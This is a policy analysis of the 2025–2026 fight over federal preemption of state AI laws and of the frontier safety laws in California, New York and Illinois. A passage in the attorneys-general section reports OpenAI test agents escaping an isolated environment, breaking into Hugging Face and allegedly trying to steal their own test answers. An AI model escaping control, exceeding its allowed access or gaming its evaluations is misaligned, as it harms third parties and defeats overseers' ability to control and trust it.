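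Commerce also kept postponing the broadband condition. Arielle Roth, who heads the department's telecommunications agency, announced the first delay on March 6 (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). At a House hearing on June 30, she said the agency had made "no final decision" on AI laws and promised to issue guidance on the leftover money that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency said further guidance would not come soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for it on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

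States without AI laws were also waiting for the money, so the delay didn't work well as a punishment for regulating AI. In June, California and Illinois were the only states whose main broadband plans still lacked federal approval. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, suspected that the administration was delaying the plans because both states were heavily Democratic, but Roth denied it.

The Justice Department acted against one state law, joining a lawsuit in April by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's discrimination law. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). The department did not answer when reporters asked whether the task force was involved, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued in its complaint that the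 law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The complaint therefore did not test the argument about trade between states. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled.

On March 20, the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework, asking it to preempt state AI laws that were out of step with the administration's approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework was closer to a list of priorities than a bill, and Axios expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything into one law that could win votes from both parties. By June, a bipartisan draft in the House had drawn sharp criticism from both Republicans and Democrats.

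The FTC finally proposed its statement on July 1, when its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on it. The FTC (2026) argued that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers toward some other goal. It also argued that because federal law forbids deception, it overrides a state law that requires companies to deceive.

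Suppose a bank asks an AI model which loan applicants are likely to repay. The developer fears liability under a state discrimination law, so it adjusts the scores without telling the bank. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the FTC's theory, the hidden adjustment could be deceptive, and the developer could not use the state law as a defense.

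But the developer could tell the bank about the adjustment, and if that satisfies both laws, it is hard to see why the state law must give way. In December, Bullock had made a similar point about Colorado's original law, adding that it forbade only discrimination that was already illegal. In comments filed with two other groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the FTC that it cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF 2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the statement itself preempts nothing and that courts may not accept its reasoning.

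Even if they did, it would probably have little effect on frontier AI laws, because a developer can publish a safety plan and report serious incidents without changing its model's answers. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

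State lawmakers kept legislating on AI, and by June they had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, some of them sponsored by Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored a frontier AI bill in Illinois, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

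These totals do not show what states would have done without the order. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, told Fierce Network that some states might choose not to fight to get their broadband money sooner. White House officials also called legislators in Republican states to get them to change bills the White House disliked. Such pressure does not depend on a legal argument, and a state legislator who depends on Trump's voters has good reason to take it seriously.

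### The case for one national standard

The best argument for a single rule concerns small companies. Much of the cost of obeying a law is the same for companies of any size, because lawyers have to read it and engineers may have to change the product. If this costs $30,000 per state, complying in twenty states would cost $600,000, which could ruin a startup but would barely affect Microsoft. State laws meant to restrain large AI companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

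Another argument for preemption is that one state should not decide for the others. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest state's law everywhere. If that state is California, Californians would be setting rules for Texans, who cannot vote there. Scalise warned that states like California could "wreck the ability to innovate in artificial intelligence". Trump's argument about China adds urgency, because even modest delays could matter if the lead in AI is small.

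The argument about small companies hardly applies to frontier AI laws, which bind only a few very large developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also largely overlap, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute. A company that has written a safety framework for California has probably done much of the work for New York. Bullock says SB 53 requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. Illinois does add a real cost by requiring an independent audit.

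One large state can end up setting rules for the country. Congress can fix that by writing a national rule, but the July moratorium didn't include one, and Trump's order called for one without providing it. Bullock thinks supporters of preemption talk about a "federal framework" because voters like that idea much better than stopping states from regulating AI. The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports replacing fifty rules with one much more than it supports replacing them with none.

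As for China, Trump did not estimate in either his post or his order how much state laws slow American developers. Publishing a safety plan probably takes very little time compared with training a frontier model. His argument would be much stronger against a law that made developers stop or wait for permission, which could delay them far more.

The order may have made the patchwork of AI rules worse. A company could risk FTC enforcement if it changed its model to comply with Colorado's law, or state enforcement if it didn't. Arnold & Porter warned that companies might not know how to satisfy both regulators until a court ruled on the theory.

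### What the industry gained

The president could sign the executive order without Congress, where a preemption statute needed votes from both parties. The industry's allies fell back on the order, which suggests they had much more influence in the White House than in Congress.

The order supports this reading. It adopted a constitutional argument that Andreessen Horowitz had published three months earlier, and it gave Sacks a role in almost every step. Still, Trump had his own reasons. He believed that AI investment was driving the economy, and he complained that states were producing "Woke AI". When his agencies acted, they targeted what he saw as ideological bias. The lawsuit and the FTC statement were both aimed at Colorado's discrimination law, not at the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

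The order also gave the industry much weaker protection than a statute would have. Judges would have had to apply a preemption law, and a later president could not have repealed it alone. The order relied on agencies that missed their deadlines and on legal theories that even some supporters of preemption doubted, and the next president can revoke it. It could still frighten state legislatures that believed they might lose federal money, but the threat became less credible as the deadlines passed. Trump wrote in the order that he needed Congress to create a national standard.

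## State attorneys general and state legislators as allies

The moratorium and the executive order directly threatened the legislators who write state AI laws and the attorneys general who enforce them. Both groups fought back starting in May 2025, at first for reasons that had little to do with frontier AI.

### What the officials stood to lose

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Voters in 43 states elect theirs, so most attorneys general do not owe their jobs to the governor or anyone in Washington. They deal with companies mainly through consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws let an attorney general demand documents from a company, sue it for penalties and ask a judge to order changes to its products, even in a state that has not passed an AI law.

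According to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the moratorium would probably have left that power alone because it spared technology-neutral laws. Attorneys general still objected because they feared losing parts of state privacy laws, such as a consumer's right to opt out of certain automated decisions. They had also resisted preemption in the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, so they would probably defend state authority over almost any technology.

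Their experience with social media companies made them more suspicious. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, said in *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech".

Legislators were defending their right to make law, though many did not object to a national rule. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, said Trump's executive order on AI disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, but he supported a single national framework if Congress wrote it (KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, similarly complained that Trump had the sequence "backward",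 blocking state protections in the hope that Congress might act later (North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025)).

### Letters to Congress

State officials sent Congress a series of joint letters in 2025 and 2026. The party figures for attorneys general are counts of the published signers and include the District of Columbia's attorney general as a Democrat. The remaining signers were independents or came from US territories.

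| Date | Signers | Democrats | Republicans | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | 40 attorneys general | 23 | 15 | Against the ten-year moratorium |
| June 3, 2025 | 260 legislators, 50 states | 129 | 130 | Against the ten-year moratorium |
| November 24, 2025 | 280 legislators, 43 states | 176 | 103 | Against preemption in the defense bill |
| November 25, 2025 | 36 attorneys general | 22 | 11 | Against a federal ban on state AI laws |
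| February 10, 2026 | 40 attorneys general | 20 | 18 | Against the House's Kids Online Safety Act, for the Senate's |
| June 16, 2026 | 203 legislators, 42 states | 104 | 98 | Against a three-year ban in a House draft |
| September 23, 2026 | 26 attorneys general | 24 | 1 | For federal rules on frontier AI, with no preemption |

The National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), a bipartisan body for legislators and their staff, argued in mid-May 2025 that states needed flexibility on matters such as fraud and privacy. Skrmetti and the attorneys general of New Hampshire, Colorado and Vermont then led 36 colleagues in the letter of May 16. They called the ban "irresponsible" and said it would wreck reasonable efforts to prevent known harms, including explicit deepfakes, election interference and consumer deception.

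Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, had defended the moratorium at a hearing earlier that week. He argued that no agency operating in every state could comply if 1,000 pending state bills became law, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Google called the moratorium "an important first step".

In June, Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the legislators' letter. Its signers described states as "laboratories of democracy" that could react faster than Congress. Later that month, six Democratic attorneys general sent a separate letter about privacy, arguing against waiting a decade for federal action on immediate harms, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025).

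AI safety groups were much more involved in the legislators' letters than in those from the attorneys general. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped organize the June letter, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The attorneys general could work through their own professional body, the National Association of Attorneys General, which issued the May letter as official policy.

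The 40 attorneys general are a large majority of the 56 in the states, the District of Columbia and the territories. The 260 legislators are under 4% of roughly 7,400 nationwide, and they were the ones advocates could find and persuade, so their signatures don't show what most legislators thought. Gathering them still took some organizing, especially to get signers from all 50 states and an almost even party split.

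ARI announced "over 290" signers for the state legislators' November letter, but the party breakdown in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* adds up to 280. Between the June and November letters, the number of Democratic signers rose by 47 and the number of Republican signers fell by 27. The two letters contain almost the same sentence about young people online, seniors facing AI scams, and workers and creators, so the organizers probably reused a draft.

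The Republican attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, who had signed in May, also dropped out in November, while Idaho's joined. Trump had publicly demanded a federal standard a week earlier, which may have discouraged some of them. But a missing signature is weak evidence of agreement with Trump, since one of the five, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, later signed the boldest letter.

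The eleven Republicans who signed the letter openly opposed the block on state AI regulation that their party's president wanted. Republican attorneys general from Utah and New Hampshire led the letter with their counterparts from New York and North Carolina. The signers warned about scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

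In June 2026, legislators sent another letter, this one opposing a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, and ARI helped organize and write the letter, according to Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Nearly 100 Republicans still signed it, six months after Trump's order.

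### From warnings to lawsuits

While they were writing to Congress, attorneys general were also pressuring the companies. In August 2025, 44 of them warned 13 technology companies, including Google and Meta, that they would be held accountable if they harmed children. The attorneys general cited internal Meta documents approving AI assistants that would flirt with children as young as eight (Mobley, 2025, *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say*). In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or encourage false beliefs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*).

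Such letters have no legal force, according to The American Bazaar, but they warn companies that formal action may follow. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over alleged safety risks in ChatGPT. That month, a coalition of states subpoenaed the company, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

Then, in July, OpenAI lost control of AI agents while testing their hacking ability. The agents included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. They escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety", according to City & State PA (2026).

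Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Sam Altman in early August. They alleged that an OpenAI agent had been trying to steal the answers to its own test, and that Hugging Face had detected the break-in and called the FBI before OpenAI knew its technology was responsible. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the riskiest hacking tests until it could run them safely, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish its findings.

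In September, New York's Letitia James led 25 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate frontier AI. They blamed the break-in partly on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and, in their view, can teach it to use reckless means. They quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

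The attorneys general's demands resemble an AI safety group's program. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists expert federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents with public findings, and international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence". The attorneys general also wanted Congress to leave state laws alone and let state officials enforce the federal rules.

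On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Seven were Republicans, from Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and the eighth was Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety. Idaho's complaint mentions a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

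They asked for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are safe. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the condition as showing that the models are aligned with human values. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not go nearly that far.

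A court may well refuse that request. Consumer protection law covers what a company sells and what it tells customers, so it is an awkward basis for controlling research inside a laboratory. The attorneys general also allege a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. That claim fits the request better because it does not require showing that a customer was deceived. They would still have to persuade a judge that future models pose a real enough danger.

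OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual chats. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, though Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

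OpenAI is right that a lawsuit has limits, because an order against it would not bind Anthropic or Google. Lawsuits are also slow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children, and the states' trial over teenage social media addiction ended only in August 2026, when Meta agreed to settle for $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures. If the OpenAI cases took as long, they would end in 2029.

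### Where the agendas part

The 2025 letters give little sign that these officials were worried about catastrophe. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* gives examples of state laws worth protecting, including rules on deepfakes, rent-setting software and spam calls, but none on frontier safety. AI safety advocates gained these officials as allies against preemption without having to convince them that AI might cause human extinction.

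By the autumn of 2026, attorneys general of both parties were describing catastrophic risk in official documents. The Hugging Face break-in probably did more to cause this than years of advocacy, because it gave prosecutors a real incident to consider, not only forecasts, and it resembled the crimes they already handle. Kwame Raoul of Illinois said the agents' actions would likely have been crimes if a human had done them.

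The two parties then acted on the concern differently. Every Democratic state attorney general signed the September letter, but Drummond was the only Republican to sign. The letter asked a Republican Congress for regulation that Trump's administration had rejected, and one of its signers, Connecticut's William Tong, called Trump "worse than useless". A lawsuit let Republicans attack OpenAI without asking Trump for anything. Bird and the attorneys general of Montana and West Virginia had signed neither letter against AI preemption in 2025, yet all three sued in October.

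About a dozen of the 28 Republican attorneys general signed neither of those letters, but that does not mean they sided with the federal government. Several had signed the August 2025 warning about children, and Florida's later sued OpenAI.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, a Democrat, was one of the most open to preemption among those who wrote to Congress. He had helped lead the May 2025 letter but wrote separately that November. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he opposed a broad moratorium but said the best federal law would "in most areas, preempt state authority", so long as its standards were strong and state attorneys general could enforce them. He also criticized his own state's AI law for imposing unnecessary costs on employers.

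MacKenzie reports in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that ARI's president, Brad Carson, was open to a similar bargain when his group released the legislators' letter in June 2025. Advocates like him want state laws as a way to regulate developers, which a strong federal rule could do instead, while many state officials want to keep the power to make and enforce those laws for its own sake. By September 2026, even Weiser had signed a letter that ruled out preemption entirely.

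The advocates worry more about a deal that protects children but gives up frontier safety laws. In June 2026 the White House was offering to support child-safety legislation in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, according to Tech Times. Attorneys general had already opposed two federal children's bills, partly because the bills would override state law. They opposed the House's Kids Online Safety Act in February. In May, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, which would have preempted state rules on matters such as social media and AI chatbots, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026).

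Those refusals are only limited evidence that the attorneys general would defend frontier AI laws by themselves. Both bills also threatened the states' own child-safety laws, so the attorneys general did not have to choose between protecting children and protecting frontier laws.

The legislators' June 2026 letter came closer to testing that choice, because the House draft targeted rules on developing models. But the laws they listed as at risk dealt with copyright, child abuse images, discrimination and privacy. The legislators also warned that technology companies would use the draft's broad wording against other state laws. A narrower draft could meet most of those objections and still override state frontier safety laws.

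## Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted the first of the three state frontier AI laws in September 2025. New York's governor then replaced her state's bill with text based on California's law, and Illinois copied much of the same wording in 2026, so the three laws overlap heavily. None of them bans companies from releasing a dangerous model, although the California and New York legislatures had each passed a bill that would have.

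### California writes the template

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047 and asked a panel of experts what to do instead. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action officially sponsored the bill. Its supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, as well as Common Sense Media, the state labor federation and a council of iron workers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic also backed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and other business groups opposed it.

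The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

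Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, but they must still report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples are a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

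Each company decides what its own framework requires. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach". It also reports that, "to address opposition concerns", legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm.

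The committee's own staff linked the cuts to the opponents' objections, which is unusually direct evidence of industry influence. The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other large technology companies helped weaken the bill.

Some senators still opposed the bill after the cuts. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0 in May, before the Assembly added the safety duties, but it approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill had enough votes to pass either way, so Wiener probably most needed to satisfy Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill and who signed this one on September 29.

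### New York passes something stronger

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman, and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores said that AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that some had released models without publishing safety information. He sent the companies a draft months before introducing the bill. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said that some replied in detail, while venture capital groups that had declined to comment later paid to fight the bill.

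As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required annual independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. Fines could reach 5% of what a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for repeat violations. By June, before anyone had voted on the bill, it had lost those three provisions, and fixed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations had replaced the percentages. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million.

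The bill still banned deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the party counts in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, it passed 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate, where every Republican who voted supported it.

Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, then asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads on RAISE more than six million times. Other ads warned that overregulation could cost New York thousands of technology jobs.

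### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can propose edits to a bill that legislators have already passed. If they agree, the governor signs the bill and they pass the edits as an amendment the next year. In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with a minimally changed version of SB 53, Lapowsky reported in Transformer (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). Axios confirmed this from its own sources in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After legislators won some concessions, Hochul signed the bill later that month and the replacement text on March 27, 2026.

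In the table below, the second column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as both houses passed it. The third relies on Lapowsky and on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and the last follows the amendment the Senate published.

| Provision | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
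|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | How the company "approaches" risks | "In detail", how the company "handles" risks |
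| Incidents to report | Events that give evidence of increased risk | Events that have done harm | Mostly events that have done harm |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Small models trained on a large model's output | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No provision | No provision |

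The ban on deployment was the largest loss. If a company's tests found that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the bill as passed would have barred the company from releasing the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The final law requires the company to summarize the results and follow its own framework, and lets it release the model if that framework permits.

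Because the main duties depend on revenue, they don't cover companies that train powerful models before selling anything. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as an example. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so.

The last row concerns "knowledge distillation", in which a company uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. China's DeepSeek reportedly used this method, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook". Removing the clause may have mattered less than the source implied, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total.

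The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 tested the narrower definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents were acting without a user's request. The original bill made such behavior reportable if it gave evidence of increased danger. Under the final text, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force, but California's was, and it uses the same definition.

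Some of the changes made the law stronger. The final text counts a risk to more than 50 people as catastrophic, down from 100 in the legislature's version, and adds the confidential summaries about internally used models. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge developers for its costs. Gounardes called the law "the strongest law in the country", which was defensible at the time because it improved on California's in several places. But it was still much weaker than the bill he had passed. The attorney general also lost an express power to seek court orders against violators, and the start date moved from about March 2026 to January 1, 2027.

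### Why she changed it

Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation had made a similar complaint in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, arguing that the attorney general would have great freedom to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". That is a fair objection to the ban on deployment, but it does not explain why the fines were cut from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific.

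Lapowsky's sources suspected that the super PACs had influenced Hochul's edits to the RAISE Act. Leading the Future released an ad attacking Bores and the act in the week that the edits became public, many months before his congressional primary. One source, who disliked the edits, offered a guess: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000, so she had money to consider on both sides. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected the decision.

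According to the same sources, Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had requested in its talks with legislators, and the group preferred some of the bill's wording to California's. This is further evidence against the theory that she simply gave lobbyists what they wanted. Copying California also protected her from the charge that New York was adding to a patchwork of state AI laws, just as Trump was preparing his order against them.

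The text of Hochul's proposal is better evidence of industry influence than guesses about her motives. Three months earlier, California legislators had cut their maximum fine to $1 million and raised their revenue threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, and her proposal used both figures. The concessions the industry won in California therefore helped it in New York, even if no lobbyist changed Hochul's mind.

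Legislators had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but they chose to negotiate. In return, they got the new reporting deadline and the new office.

### Illinois brings back the auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored it. The House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, helped shape the law, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

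Most duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's, but its fines and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents match New York's. Unlike either state's law, it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

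California had dropped audits in September 2025, and New York's sponsors had dropped them before the June vote. The Illinois audit clause repeats almost word for word the one New York abandoned. A provision that lobbying or compromise removes in one state can evidently return in another once the rest of the law is familiar.

A TechNet representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard to measure companies against, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The final law partly avoids this problem by having auditors compare a company with its own promises. But Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, pointed out that a company might do everything in its framework, and the auditor might confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out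 in the world." An auditor who judged whether the model was safe would tell the public far more, but would have to make the kind of subjective judgments TechNet objected to.

Illinois advocates also made concessions. Edly-Allen's earlier bill, also called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), included a public computing cluster, and Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have made large chatbot companies publish child-protection plans. The final law includes neither provision. Illinois also went back to California's looser wording, under which a framework describes how a company "approaches" risks. The framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, a year after the whistleblower and registration rules, which gives developers time to prepare, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*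 (2026).

### Why some developers went along

Advocates won transparency rules in three large Democratic states, often with Republican votes. In California and New York, though, advocates first had to give up a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models and accept much smaller fines. None of the three laws gives injured people a new right to sue a developer. The remaining requirements were light enough for several leading companies to accept.

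In a letter supporting SB 53, the Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They wanted the bill to pass and so had reason to play down its burden, but New York's final text includes a similar finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. A company that already writes and follows a framework loses little when the law requires one, and it gains some protection against rivals that would save time by skipping the work. Bores made a similar argument when he said the law should counter "the extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut".

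OpenAI's stated reason was uniformity. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the federal government was better placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could develop "aligned frameworks" and so set a direction for the country. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's people and 40% of its AI market. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

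A company that wants aligned laws has reason to support the next state that adopts California's text and to fight the next one that adds a ban. It may also want Congress to adopt the same text and then stop states from passing stronger laws. After Newsom signed SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association called on Congress to "advance a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. OpenAI's side was divided over these laws, since the company's president was helping to fund the super PAC that attacked RAISE a few months before OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

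### How much the laws bind

Critics who want stronger rules say these laws mostly require what careful companies already do. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first proposal and a veto, since California already imposed the same duties on the same companies. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favorable to the Illinois law but notes that the law's audits, too, check companies against their own standards.

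The laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. A company can now face a fine for ignoring the framework it publishes or for misleading the public about whether it is following it. But the company may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model is about to fail a test could therefore lower the standard first. The embarrassment might stop it, but the change would not by itself be illegal.

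The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with the full set of duties. A developer with several violations could owe several fines, but the fines alone are unlikely to deter it from releasing a model worth billions.

The criticism is weaker for the parts of these laws that give the government information, because incident reports, whistleblower protections in California and Illinois, and regular summaries of internal use don't depend on how ambitious a company's framework is. The summaries may be the most valuable, because developers can use their most capable models for months before the public knows they exist. AEI defends the general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so the right place to start is making developers disclose their commitments and keep them.

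Business critics think even this is too much. Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the RAISE Act showed no concrete public benefit and no "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today." The objection about urgency looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in. TechNet's concern about audits is more serious, because nobody has yet audited a company under a law like this, and a bad audit could reassure the public about a dangerous company.

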